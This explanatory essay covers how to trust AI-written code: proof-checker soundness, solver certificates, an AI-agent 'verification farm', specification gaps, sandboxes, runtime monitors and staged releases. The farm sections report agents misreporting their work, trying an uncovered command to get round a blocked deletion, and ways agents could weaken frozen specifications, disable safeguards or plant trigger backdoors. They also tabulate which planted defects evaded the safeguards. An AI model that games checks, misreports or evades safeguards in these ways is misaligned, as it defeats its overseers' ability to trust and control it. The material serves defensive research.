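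In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues for a smaller kernel. Isabelle has no built-in rules for inductive types. Code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler objects, and the kernel checks each step, so it should reject the construction if that code makes a mistake. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that someone might discover a terrible one tomorrow. Lean's larger kernel has the advantage of running recursive functions directly, while a system with a simpler kernel has to justify each step of the calculation.

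Breitner is trying to get some of the benefit of a small kernel without replacing Lean's. His tool, lean-inductive-models, translates inductive types into simpler forms that are easier to check. It caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from one of the August errors.

Developers can also prove that the checker itself is correct. Kumar's company uses Candle, a verified proof checker that he helped to write. Mario Carneiro and others are working on such a proof for lean4lean, but they have not yet finished the part about inductive types nested inside one another, the feature which the Collatz proof used.

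A proof can show that a kernel follows the rules of its logic, but people need other reasons to believe that those rules are free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Because Carneiro's group is writing its proof in Lean, a bug in Lean's current kernel could in principle hide a mistake in that proof.

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, disagree about how well all this will work. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of examination by experienced Lean programmers before anyone finds the flaw. Max expects this to happen and thinks training will keep producing models that cheat. Thomas, who writes Lean tools, thinks such tricks are fragile. For example, the faulty definition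 in the Collatz proof causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. But Thomas also expects people to find more soundness bugs.

If the zip library came with Lean proofs, the developer of the email app could check them with current versions of the official kernel and nanoda and look for unusual axioms. If everything passed, the theorems would very likely be true, though they might still leave out something important.

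### Why "no solution" is harder to trust than a solution

Verus and SPARK depend on a solver's report that no values satisfy a formula, and solvers have no small kernel.

If a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by putting them into the formula. A report that no such values exist is harder to check, because a large formula has too many combinations to try. With 300 true-or-false variables, there are about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification depends on this second kind of answer, as do some security analyses, which rely on a solver to report that no attack exists or that no cheaper defence would work.

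Solvers sometimes report that a problem has no solution when it has one. Philipp found that z3, which Verus uses, made this mistake on a simple problem about sets. Three other solvers made similar mistakes on different problems. One of them, clasp, also reported a solution as the best possible when a better one existed.

### A certificate for four clauses

A solver can support its answer with a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Philipp gives an example with two variables, x and y, each of which is true or false. The formula has four clauses, and all of them have to be true at once:

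1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y works, because each of the four combinations makes one clause false. A certificate can prove this in two steps, which continue the numbering.

Step 5 states that x must be true and cites clauses 1 and 2. The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but that makes clause 2 false. The assumption was wrong, so the checker adds "x" as clause 5.

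Step 6 states that the formula has no solution and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4 as the reason. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 forbids x and y from both being true. These clauses contradict each other, so the checker accepts the certificate.

The certificate lists the clauses in the order the checker needs them. An older format leaves out these hints, so its checkers have to search for the right clauses. With the hints, a checker can be simple enough for someone to prove it correct, even though certificates for hard problems can be several gigabytes long.

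Conditions about programs usually also involve numbers. Suppose a solver reports that no numbers satisfy x ≥ y + 5, y ≥ 2 and x ≤ 6. Its certificate can list how many times to add each inequality, which here is once. The checker only has to add them to get x + y + 6 ≥ x + y + 7, which simplifies to the false statement 6 ≥ 7.

A certificate is only as trustworthy as its checker, and Philipp found soundness bugs in three checkers. One accepted a final step that had no justification. Another misread a number with a leading zero and so refuted a different formula from the one in the file.

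A solver can also misread the problem. Sundance, a new solver for program verification, ignored instructions to withdraw earlier assumptions and gave a valid proof that the wrong set of assumptions was contradictory. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself and make sure the proof is about that problem.

### The verification farm

Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had AI agents build new certificate checkers and prove them correct, using a system he calls a verification farm. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and no human reviewed the code or the proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, about 5,100 lines.

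The farm produces a checker in four stages:

1. An agent writes a specification in Isabelle, covering what the formulas mean and which steps a certificate may use. It also writes a checker and proves that the checker accepts a certificate only if the certificate's conclusion is true. Isabelle turns this checker into a program.
2. The human checks that the specification matches the intention, while other agents look for counterexamples. Each counterexample becomes a test that the checker must reject. The farm then freezes the specification.
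3. Another agent writes a faster checker in Rust and proves it correct with Verus, using a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
4. A separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean start and runs all the checks again, because the farm does not count an agent's evidence about its own work.

Freezing the specification matters because weakening it is the easiest way to prove a program correct. If an agent tries to edit a frozen file, a hook is supposed to block the change. An agent that finds a specification unworkable can report the problem but can't fix it.

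Most certificate formats have both an Isabelle checker and a Rust checker, so a false certificate would have to pass two checkers that were proved correct with different tools. The Rust checkers are fast enough to make this practical. On the largest certificate from one solver, the Rust checker was 30 to 45 times as fast as the Isabelle one. For formulas like the four-clause example, it was as fast as the best unverified checker.

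Each product also comes with a manifest, which lists everything its users still have to trust (in effect, the trusted computing base) and gives a reason for each item. The list includes any step that an agent assumed without proof, the code that reads input files and the code that prints the result. A tool compares the manifest with the code and raises an error if they differ. Nobody outside the agents' environment signs the manifest yet, so an agent with enough access could alter it.

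### Checking the solver that checked the checkers

Verus used z3 to verify the Rust checkers, so at first their proofs depended on one of the solvers that the farm was supposed to make trustworthy. Philipp had the agents modify z3 to write certificates, and then checked every answer that Verus relied on for the three Rust checkers and 17 small example programs.

All 3,726 answers passed. Both main checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate checker for binary numbers of fixed length accepted the other 16. The checks took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had taken to verify the same programs.

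Both the Rust checker and the Isabelle checkers approved the answers that support the Rust checker's own proof. The Rust checker's approval may seem circular, but the Isabelle checkers were proved correct without Verus or z3.

A correct answer from z3 doesn't help if Verus sent it the wrong formula. The agents therefore built a validator that repeats the last stage of Verus's translation and compares the result with the formula z3 received. Verus's earlier stages still have to be trusted, and Philipp knows of three bugs there that let Verus accept false statements. The farm would certify those false statements too, though its own checkers don't use the features involved in the bugs.

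The example programs were all written for the farm or for an earlier tutorial by Philipp, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how many answers would pass for other people's software. If the zip library used only the features that these certificates support, its developer would not have to trust z3.

### A false proof that passed the agents' checks

The validator depends on a description of what Verus's intermediate language means. AI agents working separately from those that wrote the description reviewed it six times. It failed four of the reviews, although the validator had reported complete success every time.

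In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a file that made the farm report a false proof as both certified and validated. Two programs had split the file's text differently, so they checked different problems. After the repair, the agents compared the two programs on two million generated inputs and found no disagreement. The farm's tests now include the reviewer's file, which the farm must reject.

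Philipp considers this the strongest evidence for the farm's design, because the authors' own tests had passed and only an independent reviewer found the problem. It is good evidence that separate reviews help, but the first three rounds missed this flaw, and the sixth may have missed another.

Tests of other parts found similar gaps. The agents' tests for one file reader missed 15 of 18 deliberate mistakes, three of which could have led the farm to accept something false. The proofs about the Rust checkers originally covered the decision to accept or reject a certificate, but not the program's printed message. Verus therefore accepted a version that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The agents later extended the proofs to cover the choice of message.

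### Planting defects in the farm

Philipp also wanted to know whether the farm could stop an agent that was trying to cheat. He first asked agents to attack it on their own, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. One changed the code that prints the result before it stopped, then reported that it had created nothing.

He then switched to planting known defects and recording which ones got through:

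| Kind of defect | Planted | Got through before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty or missing translation check | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden way around a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the result | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers and the validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them. The other safeguards, which were ordinary unverified programs, let 14 of 17 through. The same agents wrote those safeguards and tested them less aggressively. Three of the gaps existed because a safeguard looked for particular file types, commands or text patterns, and the defect achieved the same effect another way.

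The validator stopped every defect, but nothing forced the agents to run it. They had run it only because they were instructed to. The farm now blocks any change to a checker unless a validation report covers that exact version.

After the repairs, none of the planted defects got through, which was expected because the repairs were designed for those defects. A reviewer from outside the farm had already got two new variants past the first repair to the code that prints the result.

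Even an agent with a legitimate aim tried to get around a safeguard. When the farm blocked it from deleting a leftover copy of the code, the agent tried another command that the safeguard didn't cover. The software running the agent blocked that command too.

### What the farm still depends on

The safeguards run under the same computer account as the agents they restrict. An agent that tried to disable them might succeed, and could then change both a frozen file and the record meant to reveal the change. Philipp suggests putting the safeguards where the agents have no access, but leaves this for later work.

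Freezing also doesn't correct a specification that was wrong from the start. Any harmful behaviour that the specification permits would pass every check, so the specification still needs a human reviewer. Nobody has proved that the copies used for the Rust checkers match the Isabelle originals, although people and agents have reviewed them and tests have compared the resulting programs.

All the agents came from one model family, and almost all were Claude Opus 5.5. This matters less for the proofs, because different kernels and solvers check them. But if the model misunderstands a standard, the agent that writes a specification and the agents that review it may all make the same mistake. Philipp suggests using a different model family for one member of each pair.

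## Who makes sure that the specification asks for the right thing?

A valid proof can be worthless if the specification is wrong. Suppose an agent writes a program to sort a list of numbers and proves that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. This mistake is easy to make. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) gives a sorting test that only compares each number in the output with the next one, so an empty list would pass.

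The specification can also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. That rules out the empty list, but the program could still try one order after another until it finds the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so a computer that tried a billion per second could take 77 years. The program could also use up the computer's memory, or send a copy of the list to a stranger, and still return the right result.

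A specification can be too weak, so that it allows results nobody wants. It can be wrong, for example if it requires the largest number first when the user wanted the smallest first. Or it can leave out something important, such as speed or privacy.

Even official standards contain mistakes. Philipp found that the standard for solvers' input files defines one operation with a misplaced parenthesis. For another operation, following the text literally gave results that differed from the solver z3's on 12,867 inputs. His specifications follow the evidently intended meaning.

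### Why only the user can settle it

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) uses sets to describe the problem. U is the set of programs the user would accept, and S is the set of programs that meet the specification. A proof shows that a program is in S, but the user wants one in U. If the specification is too weak or leaves something out, S contains programs that are not in U. If it is wrong, S excludes programs in U, perhaps all of them.

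No computer can check whether a program does what the user wants, because what the user wants exists only in their mind and the written request describes it incompletely.

Sometimes there is more than one user, and they disagree. De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or a medical device involves values as well as logic. Making the specification formal doesn't resolve such disagreements, but it lets people see which choices its writers made.

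### From single examples to complete specifications

Most users can't write a formal specification, so researchers are trying to have AI write it and let the user correct it. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean translating a user's informal intent into specifications that a computer can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops any number that appeared twice.

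A single test with the expected output settles this question. A more general specification is a condition that the program checks every time it runs, for example, that each number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. A verification tool can prove that such a condition holds for all inputs. Some specialised languages let people describe a task so completely that a tool can generate the program from the description.

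Lahiri reports promising results at several of these levels. A system called TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different results, and asks the user which result is right. If the user wants the items that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated items. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. But TiCoder can't ask about a mistake that all the candidate programs share.

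In another study, models wrote conditions for functions from large Java projects, based on descriptions of what the functions should do. These conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in the study. An older tool that infers conditions by watching programs run had missed some of those bugs. Newer models would probably catch more, but the conditions are still far from a complete specification.

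A system called 3DGen produced complete specifications by translating the written standards for 20 network formats into a specialised language. Another tool then generated provably correct programs that read these formats.

### Scoring a specification

A good specification accepts right results and rejects wrong ones. To measure this, Madeline Endres and colleagues had a model write faulty versions of a correct program. The more of these versions a specification rejects, the better it is. For example, a specification that only requires a sorting program's output to be in order would wrongly accept a faulty version that returns an empty list.

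*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) introduces a version of this method that needs tests but no program. The verifier Dafny first checks that the specification accepts the right output for each test. The method then alters that output in up to five ways and counts how many altered outputs the specification rejects.

He tried this on a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the items two lists share. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and human reviewers had labelled it strong. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5]. The specification correctly rejected [6] but accepted the incomplete answers [4] and [5], and it scored only 0.6. It didn't require the result to include all the shared items, so it would have accepted even an empty list.

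Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. It found at least three incomplete specifications that the reviewers had called strong. It also exposed mistakes in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

The scores are only as reliable as the tests and the altered outputs. Some altered outputs may be acceptable, such as [5, 4] if the order doesn't matter, so a perfect specification can score below 1. Since the method checks only outputs, it can't show that a specification permits a program that is extremely slow or leaks data.

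### Comparing several descriptions

Using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification avoids some of these problems. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number. A fast program that returned an empty list would fail, because its results have to match the slow program's on every input.

However, matching every result can be too strict. If the items shared by two lists may come in any order, the slow program still has to choose an order, and the fast program must then use the same one. The fast program must also reproduce any mistake in the slow one.

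*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) compares three descriptions of a program: its code, its formal conditions, and an English explanation. Dafny checks that the code meets the conditions. GPT-4 then recreates one description from another in five ways, and each new version has to match the original. For example, it writes new code from the conditions alone, without seeing the function's real name, which might give away its purpose. If the conditions are too weak, the new code will probably behave differently from the original.

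On textbook-level programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in a human-written collection. But this approach can only find disagreements among the three descriptions. If GPT-4 always takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, all three may agree and still not be what the user wanted.

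The user therefore still has to confirm that the specification means what they intended. De Moura suggests having AI explain formal specifications in plain language. This would help many people, but a model that misread the specification could give a reassuring but false explanation.

Councilman and colleagues instead designed a formal language close enough to English for users to read the specification themselves. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct AI-written programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well Astrogator checks programs against specifications, not how often users notice that a specification is wrong.

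### A backdoor that the theorem allows

A specification can look complete to an expert and still permit sabotage. Philipp gives an example from his verification farm, whose agents built programs that check solvers' certificates. The main theorem about one checker guarantees that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution, but the theorem doesn't require the checker to accept any certificate.

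A checker that rejected every certificate would therefore satisfy the theorem, much as the empty list satisfies the weak sorting specification. The farm would notice this, because it runs the checker on 14 examples and on larger collections of certificates. But an agent could write a checker that works normally until it receives a secret trigger and then rejects valid certificates, or one that secretly copies its input to someone else. The farm's search for cheating wouldn't find either backdoor, because it looks for gaps in the proofs and these proofs have none.

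Philipp didn't build these backdoors, but another of his experiments shows how much freedom such specifications leave. He made small random changes to verified code and ran the verifier on the 492 altered versions that compiled. It rejected 396 and accepted 96, of which 32 only made the program reject more than it should.

A second theorem could require the checker to accept every valid certificate, and somebody could separately examine whether the checker leaks data. But a reviewer first has to notice that these requirements are missing. The reviewer of the Heartbleed code faced the same difficulty, although a specification has fewer lines to search.

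The zip library has the same problem. Suppose it comes with proofs that it writes only inside the chosen folder and never writes more than a set number of bytes. A library that unpacks nothing would have both properties, and so would one that unpacks everything correctly but also sends the user's attachments to a stranger.

### Is a specification quicker to read than the code?

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes that people review only specifications, while agents write code and proofs that nobody reads. Hickey estimates that this would cut review work by more than 90%, but he has not yet measured the savings. He illustrates the process with a program that forwards messages, using made-up figures of 15 lines of specification, 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof.

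The table gives numbers from Philipp's farm, comparing the specifications, including the copies used for the Rust checkers, with all the Isabelle and Rust that agents wrote for each part.

| Part of the farm | Lines of specification | Lines written by agents | Specification as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for true-or-false formulas | 302 | 9,085 | 3% |
| Certificates from z3 | 1,600 | 60,532 | 3% |
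| Certificates from clingo, another solver | 1,301 | 43,014 | 3% |
| Fixed-length binary and floating-point numbers | 895 | 12,503 | 7% |
| Verus's intermediate language | 986 | 4,347 | 23% |

So the human had far less to read, but line counts don't measure how hard the reading is. The 986 lines about Verus's intermediate language were the ones that failed four of their six reviews, although the reviewers were looking for this kind of mistake.

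A short theorem can also depend on definitions elsewhere. In Hickey's example, one rule allows the program to forward a message only if the sender may access the message's topic. A separate definition places the topic's number at byte 8 of the message. If that definition used byte 4, where the sender's number starts, the rule would look the same but check access to the wrong topic. People therefore have to review the definitions too, as Hickey intends.

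Hickey would have software run several checks before a person sees a specification. One rejects proofs that rely on unproved assumptions. Another requires proof that the program forwards at least one message, since a program that forwards nothing would satisfy the access rule. A program that forwarded only one message would still pass that check, so the software would also plant bugs in the code to see whether the proof fails. It would also compare the specification with examples from the original request.

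Hickey already uses checks of this kind every day in a project called salt, but much of the rest of his design doesn't exist yet. He has planned an experiment to find out which style of specification people understand best, but hasn't run it. In a test with five components written in Rust, having agents write specifications and proofs as well as code always cost more than having them write the code alone, but at most 2.9 times as much.

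Supporters of secure program synthesis, a research agenda with a similar goal, want AI to produce a program together with a specification of what makes it secure and a proof that the program meets it. They consider the specification the hardest part and call for better tools for finding out what people want. For example, software could show users how a program behaves in unusual cases, ask which behaviour they prefer, and work out general rules from the answers. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, by researchers behind this agenda, warns that formal code can be sloppy too.

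Livshits objects that a complete specification of a messy real application is often harder to write than the application itself. He would use formal verification only for selected parts and rely on property-based tests and strict type checking elsewhere.

A short rule that an app never shows one customer's messages to another would still be valuable, even if nobody specified the rest of the app. But this is a better argument for verification than for ending code review, because if people read only that rule, nobody checks anything it doesn't cover. Reviewing only specifications therefore seems reasonable for a zip library or a cipher, where people can describe nearly everything that matters. For an entire email app, it would leave most of the program neither proved correct nor reviewed.

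Changes to existing programs make this harder. Lahiri notes that a request such as "fix this bug" also depends on what the program already does. A specification of the fix alone wouldn't stop an agent from breaking something else.

### When agents write the specifications too

If one agent writes both the program and its specification, it can easily make the same mistake in both. Researchers built the collection that Lahiri tested by having GPT-4 write specifications and programs together and keeping the pairs that passed verification. One program was supposed to count certain parts of a string of digits, but its specification only required the count not to be negative, so a program that always returned 0 would have passed.

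Agents may also weaken a specification to make a proof easier, a danger that Hickey rates as high. Freezing the specification prevents this, but does not correct an earlier misunderstanding of the request.

A second agent can help by writing examples directly from the original request, without seeing the specification. But if both agents lack the same piece of knowledge, the examples will match the specification anyway. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three experiments with models from four families. All the models reliably caught ordinary mistakes at the limits of a range, but none detected a violation of a rule about recording the external causes of injuries in ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes. In a case about how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, models confidently described the wrong rule as correct.

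A specification that included the medical coding rule caught the violation every time. An agent could have turned that rule into a formal condition, but someone who knew medical coding had to tell it that the rule existed.

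## What can be enforced while the program runs?

A developer who can't specify everything a program should do can still limit what it can do. The software around the program enforces these limits, so the program itself can remain untrusted. This suits agent-written code because the limits work the same way whether or not anyone has read the program.

### Giving a program only what it needs

A library normally has all the powers of the program that uses it. The zip library inside the email app could read every message and send it anywhere, although it only needs to read one archive and write to one folder. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in 1975 that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires, which they called the principle of least privilege.

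A sandbox runs code with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes use capabilities. A capability is a token, such as a handle to an open file, that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Code can't forge these tokens, so it can use only the resources it has been given tokens for. An ordinary program, by contrast, can open any file its user can open if it knows the file's name.

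WebAssembly is a compact instruction format designed for sandboxes. Programmers compile code into it from languages such as C and Rust, and a program called a runtime executes the result. The code gets its own block of memory, and the runtime stops it if it tries to read or write outside that block. WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so the code has to call functions that the runtime supplies. The developer of the email app could confine the zip library in four steps:

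1. Compile the library to WebAssembly.
2. Open the archive and give the library a handle that only allows reading.
3. Create an empty folder and give the library a handle for creating files inside it.
4. Supply no network functions, and limit how much memory the library can use and how many bytes it can write.

Suppose an archive contains a file named "../startup/run-me", and the library doesn't check for "../". The library will try to create that file outside the output folder, and the runtime will block it. If an archive expands to 10 gigabytes, the runtime will stop the library at the byte limit. The developer doesn't need to know whether the library guards against either danger. Without network access, the library also can't send the attachments to a stranger, which proofs about folders and file sizes wouldn't have prevented. But it can still put wrong or malicious contents into the files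 it unpacks.

Operating systems can restrict ordinary machine code too. Programs request files and connections from the kernel through system calls, and Linux lets a program install a filter called seccomp that checks each call. The filter can refuse all network connections, but a different mechanism has to confine the library to one folder. This is because the filter receives only the type of call and raw numbers, not the file name that one of those numbers points to.

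The sandbox becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) reports that the developers of Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, used new AI tools over three weeks to find a "significant set of vulnerabilities" in it. The patched versions fixed 12 problems. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) lists two critical ones that could let code escape from the sandbox. Both involved the compilers that turn WebAssembly into machine instructions. Even a flawed sandbox helps, because an attacker needs a flaw in the runtime as well as a malicious library.

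### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Many programs need the network some of the time, so a developer might want to let a program download updates but forbid it to send anything after it reads a secret file. A runtime monitor, which watches a running program and stops actions that break a rule, can enforce this rule if it keeps a record of what the program has done.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider describes monitors as automata, which have a set of states and rules for moving between them. The rule about secret files needs two states:

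- **Nothing read.** The monitor starts here. The program may do anything, including send messages. If it reads a secret file, the monitor moves to the other state.
- **Secret read.** The program may do anything except send. The monitor never leaves this state.

Before each step the program takes, the monitor checks whether its current state allows that step. If not, it halts the program.

Monitoring works only if the monitor learns of every relevant step, can stop the program, and is out of the program's reach. The first condition is hard to meet because, as Schneider warns, a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system. For example, a program might leak a secret by looking up a web address that contains it, which reveals the secret to whoever runs the server that answers the lookup. Agents make the last condition harder to meet. In Philipp's verification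 farm, the safeguards ran under the same computer account as the agents they were supposed to restrict.

Monitors are easy to combine. If one forbids sending after a secret read and another limits disk use, running both enforces both rules.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider also worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and halt it. Such a monitor knows the steps that one run has taken so far. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with other inputs. An enforceable rule therefore has to meet three conditions:

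1. It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can make up for it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to act at some point.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Roughly, each requires that some particular bad thing never happens. For example, "no sending after reading a secret file" is a safety property, and the bad thing is the first message sent after the read.

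"Every request is eventually answered" is not a safety property, because it fails the third condition. A program that has taken a million steps without answering might still answer on the next one. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation, and halting the program would only guarantee that the request goes unanswered.

Adding a deadline of five seconds turns the rule into a safety property, since a late answer is now a definite violation. But the monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider's result is therefore only an upper limit, meaning that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

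"The output reveals nothing about the key" fails the first condition. Suppose a program reads a key that ends in 7 and then prints 7. The output reveals nothing if the program prints 7 for every key, but it reveals part of the key if the program prints the key's last digit. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the program would have printed for another key, and a monitor observes only one run.

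A developer can instead enforce a stricter rule that the program may not send anything after reading the key. This prevents it from leaking the key, but also blocks harmless messages. Stricter rules can make a program more secure but less useful, up to the extreme of not letting it run at all.

Other mechanisms can guarantee more than a monitor that can only stop a program. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. Schneider's monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver. A monitor that can also delay actions could hold the payment until the goods arrive. A proof about a program's code covers every possible run, so it can show that every request gets an answer or that a secret key never affects the output.

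### A simple program behind a complex one

The Simplex design, developed by Lui Sha, keeps a simple, trusted program ready to take over from a complex one that nobody can verify. This is useful where halting is a bad response to a fault, as in an aircraft's flight controls.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify. The other uses bubble sort, which is slow but easy to prove correct. The fast program runs first. It can change the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them, so it cannot empty the list. The component then goes through the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always correct, however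 bad the fast program is.

A Simplex monitor checks whether a command would leave the machine in a condition that the simple controller can handle, and rejects the command if it wouldn't. This is easier than checking whether the command is the right one, which may be impossible for a machine such as an aircraft. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal control software is new and sophisticated, while its backup is based on the control rules of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can control.

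The complex program must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the mechanism that switches between them, and the simple program must run soon enough to help. These parts still need proofs, but they are much smaller than the whole system. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) uses the design because verifying all the control software was often impractical.

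Simplex would work better for packing archives than for unpacking them. After the zip library compresses a file, the app could restore it with a simple verified decompressor and compare the result with the original. If they differed, the app could store the file uncompressed. When the library unpacks somebody else's archive, the app has no original to compare the output with, only the archive's CRC-32 checksum, which doesn't protect against a sabotaged library.

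### Releasing to a few users first

Some faults appear only when real people use a program. In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, 2026). In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a few users or machines, often called canaries. If their error rates or other measurements get worse, the release software can automatically return them to the old version (a rollback).

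At Meta, every change to code or settings passes through checks of this kind. Changes often go first to test machines that receive copies of real traffic, then to a few production machines or a small region, and then to more. The most useful checks compare updated machines with similar machines still running the old version, because traffic varies with the time of day.

*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Microsoft's experimentation team, reports that comparing measurements before and after the release of Office updates reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more. If the company randomly chooses which users get the new version, it can often detect changes below 1%. Among releases to Microsoft's own staff, 35% significantly changed at least one measurement that was meant to stay steady, such as the crash rate. In 79% of those cases, the change showed up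 within three days.

### How many faults staged releases catch

The most detailed figures come from Gandalf, a system that monitors updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that in eight months of 2018 the system caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on customers' host machines, and that 92.4% of its alarms for that software were correct. The system stopped 99.2% of the updates it flagged as suspicious before they reached general production, and the rest early in production. In one of the cases that reached production, the fault affected three customer subscriptions.

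Li and colleagues also report that Gandalf missed nothing in this software, meaning that no bad update caused a high-impact outage. Smaller faults may have got through. For the services that manage the cloud, they report a detection rate of 99.8%. But Gandalf raised 39 alarms there, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, or about 95%. The 99.8% figure seems to include the many harmless updates that Gandalf correctly approved.

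Other companies have published rougher numbers. The navigation app company Waze estimated that canary releases prevented a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Packt Hub. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that even a primitive version of canary releases kept several dozen bugs a month out of production. After improving it, the company caught 82% more bad releases in a quarter while making only 28% more canary releases. Better detection probably explains much of the difference, but the releases may also have become worse. KL and colleagues don't give the share of faults that Meta's checks catch.

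Staged release also means that some users encounter a fault before others do. In an example from CloudKitchens, a service runs on 18 machines, and the company adds two more to compare the old version with the new. One machine in 20 then runs the new version, so even the smallest possible test exposes 5% of the traffic to it.

Some faults also take longer to appear than a company is willing to wait. One Azure update made machines crash 24 to 72 hours after installation. Another deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. When a customer's own update later needed the folder, Gandalf wrongly identified that update as the cause of the failure.

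Staged releases offer little protection against sabotage, because malicious code can behave normally until the release is complete. And if the zip library's only flaw is that it follows "../", nothing will look wrong among the first users unless one of them receives a malicious archive.

### Monitoring instead of review

Aleti and colleagues propose that code review should continue after release. They would treat released code as provisional and have AI agents monitor its behaviour, including resource use, signs of security problems and departures from what was expected. They have no data on how well this would work.

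Past failures give mixed support for monitoring. People discovered the xz backdoor because it slowed down logins, and a monitor could detect that too. But servers with Heartbleed kept working normally while they leaked data from their memory. A monitor could have compared the size of each reply with the size of the request, but somebody would have had to think of that comparison.

Monitoring would therefore be a valuable addition to checks before release, but it seems a poor replacement for them because it can find a fault only after the fault has started to affect someone.

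### Ten real faults among 10,000 alarms

Suppose a monitor examines ten million events a day, of which ten are real faults. If it detects all ten and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless events, it still produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alarm, investigating them would occupy more than 100 people full time.

The monitor would have to be far more accurate before people could reasonably investigate every alarm:

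| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% |

A company might have a second AI model check each alarm. If that model had the same false alarm rate and made its mistakes independently, about ten false alarms a day would remain. But if the two models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.39, the average among the nine models described earlier, about 3,900 would remain.

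Monitoring a release is more manageable because the monitor evaluates whole updates, using data from many machines, instead of single events. Azure had more than 300 updates a day when Li and colleagues studied it, so false alarms on 1% of them would mean about three a day.

Even so, KL and colleagues found that false alarms took up more of Meta's effort than anything else about its checks. Engineers stopped investigating checks that often raised false alarms, and sometimes asked to delete those checks. Over a year, Meta reduced its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers try out a new check on 30 days of past data. Making a check less sensitive also reduces false alarms, but then it misses more faults.

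People may also dismiss a correct alarm. When Gandalf stopped one Azure update, the team responsible was sure something else had caused the failures and let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage. The team then found that the update was at fault, and had a fix in place by the time customers reported problems.

### Harm that a rollback cannot repair

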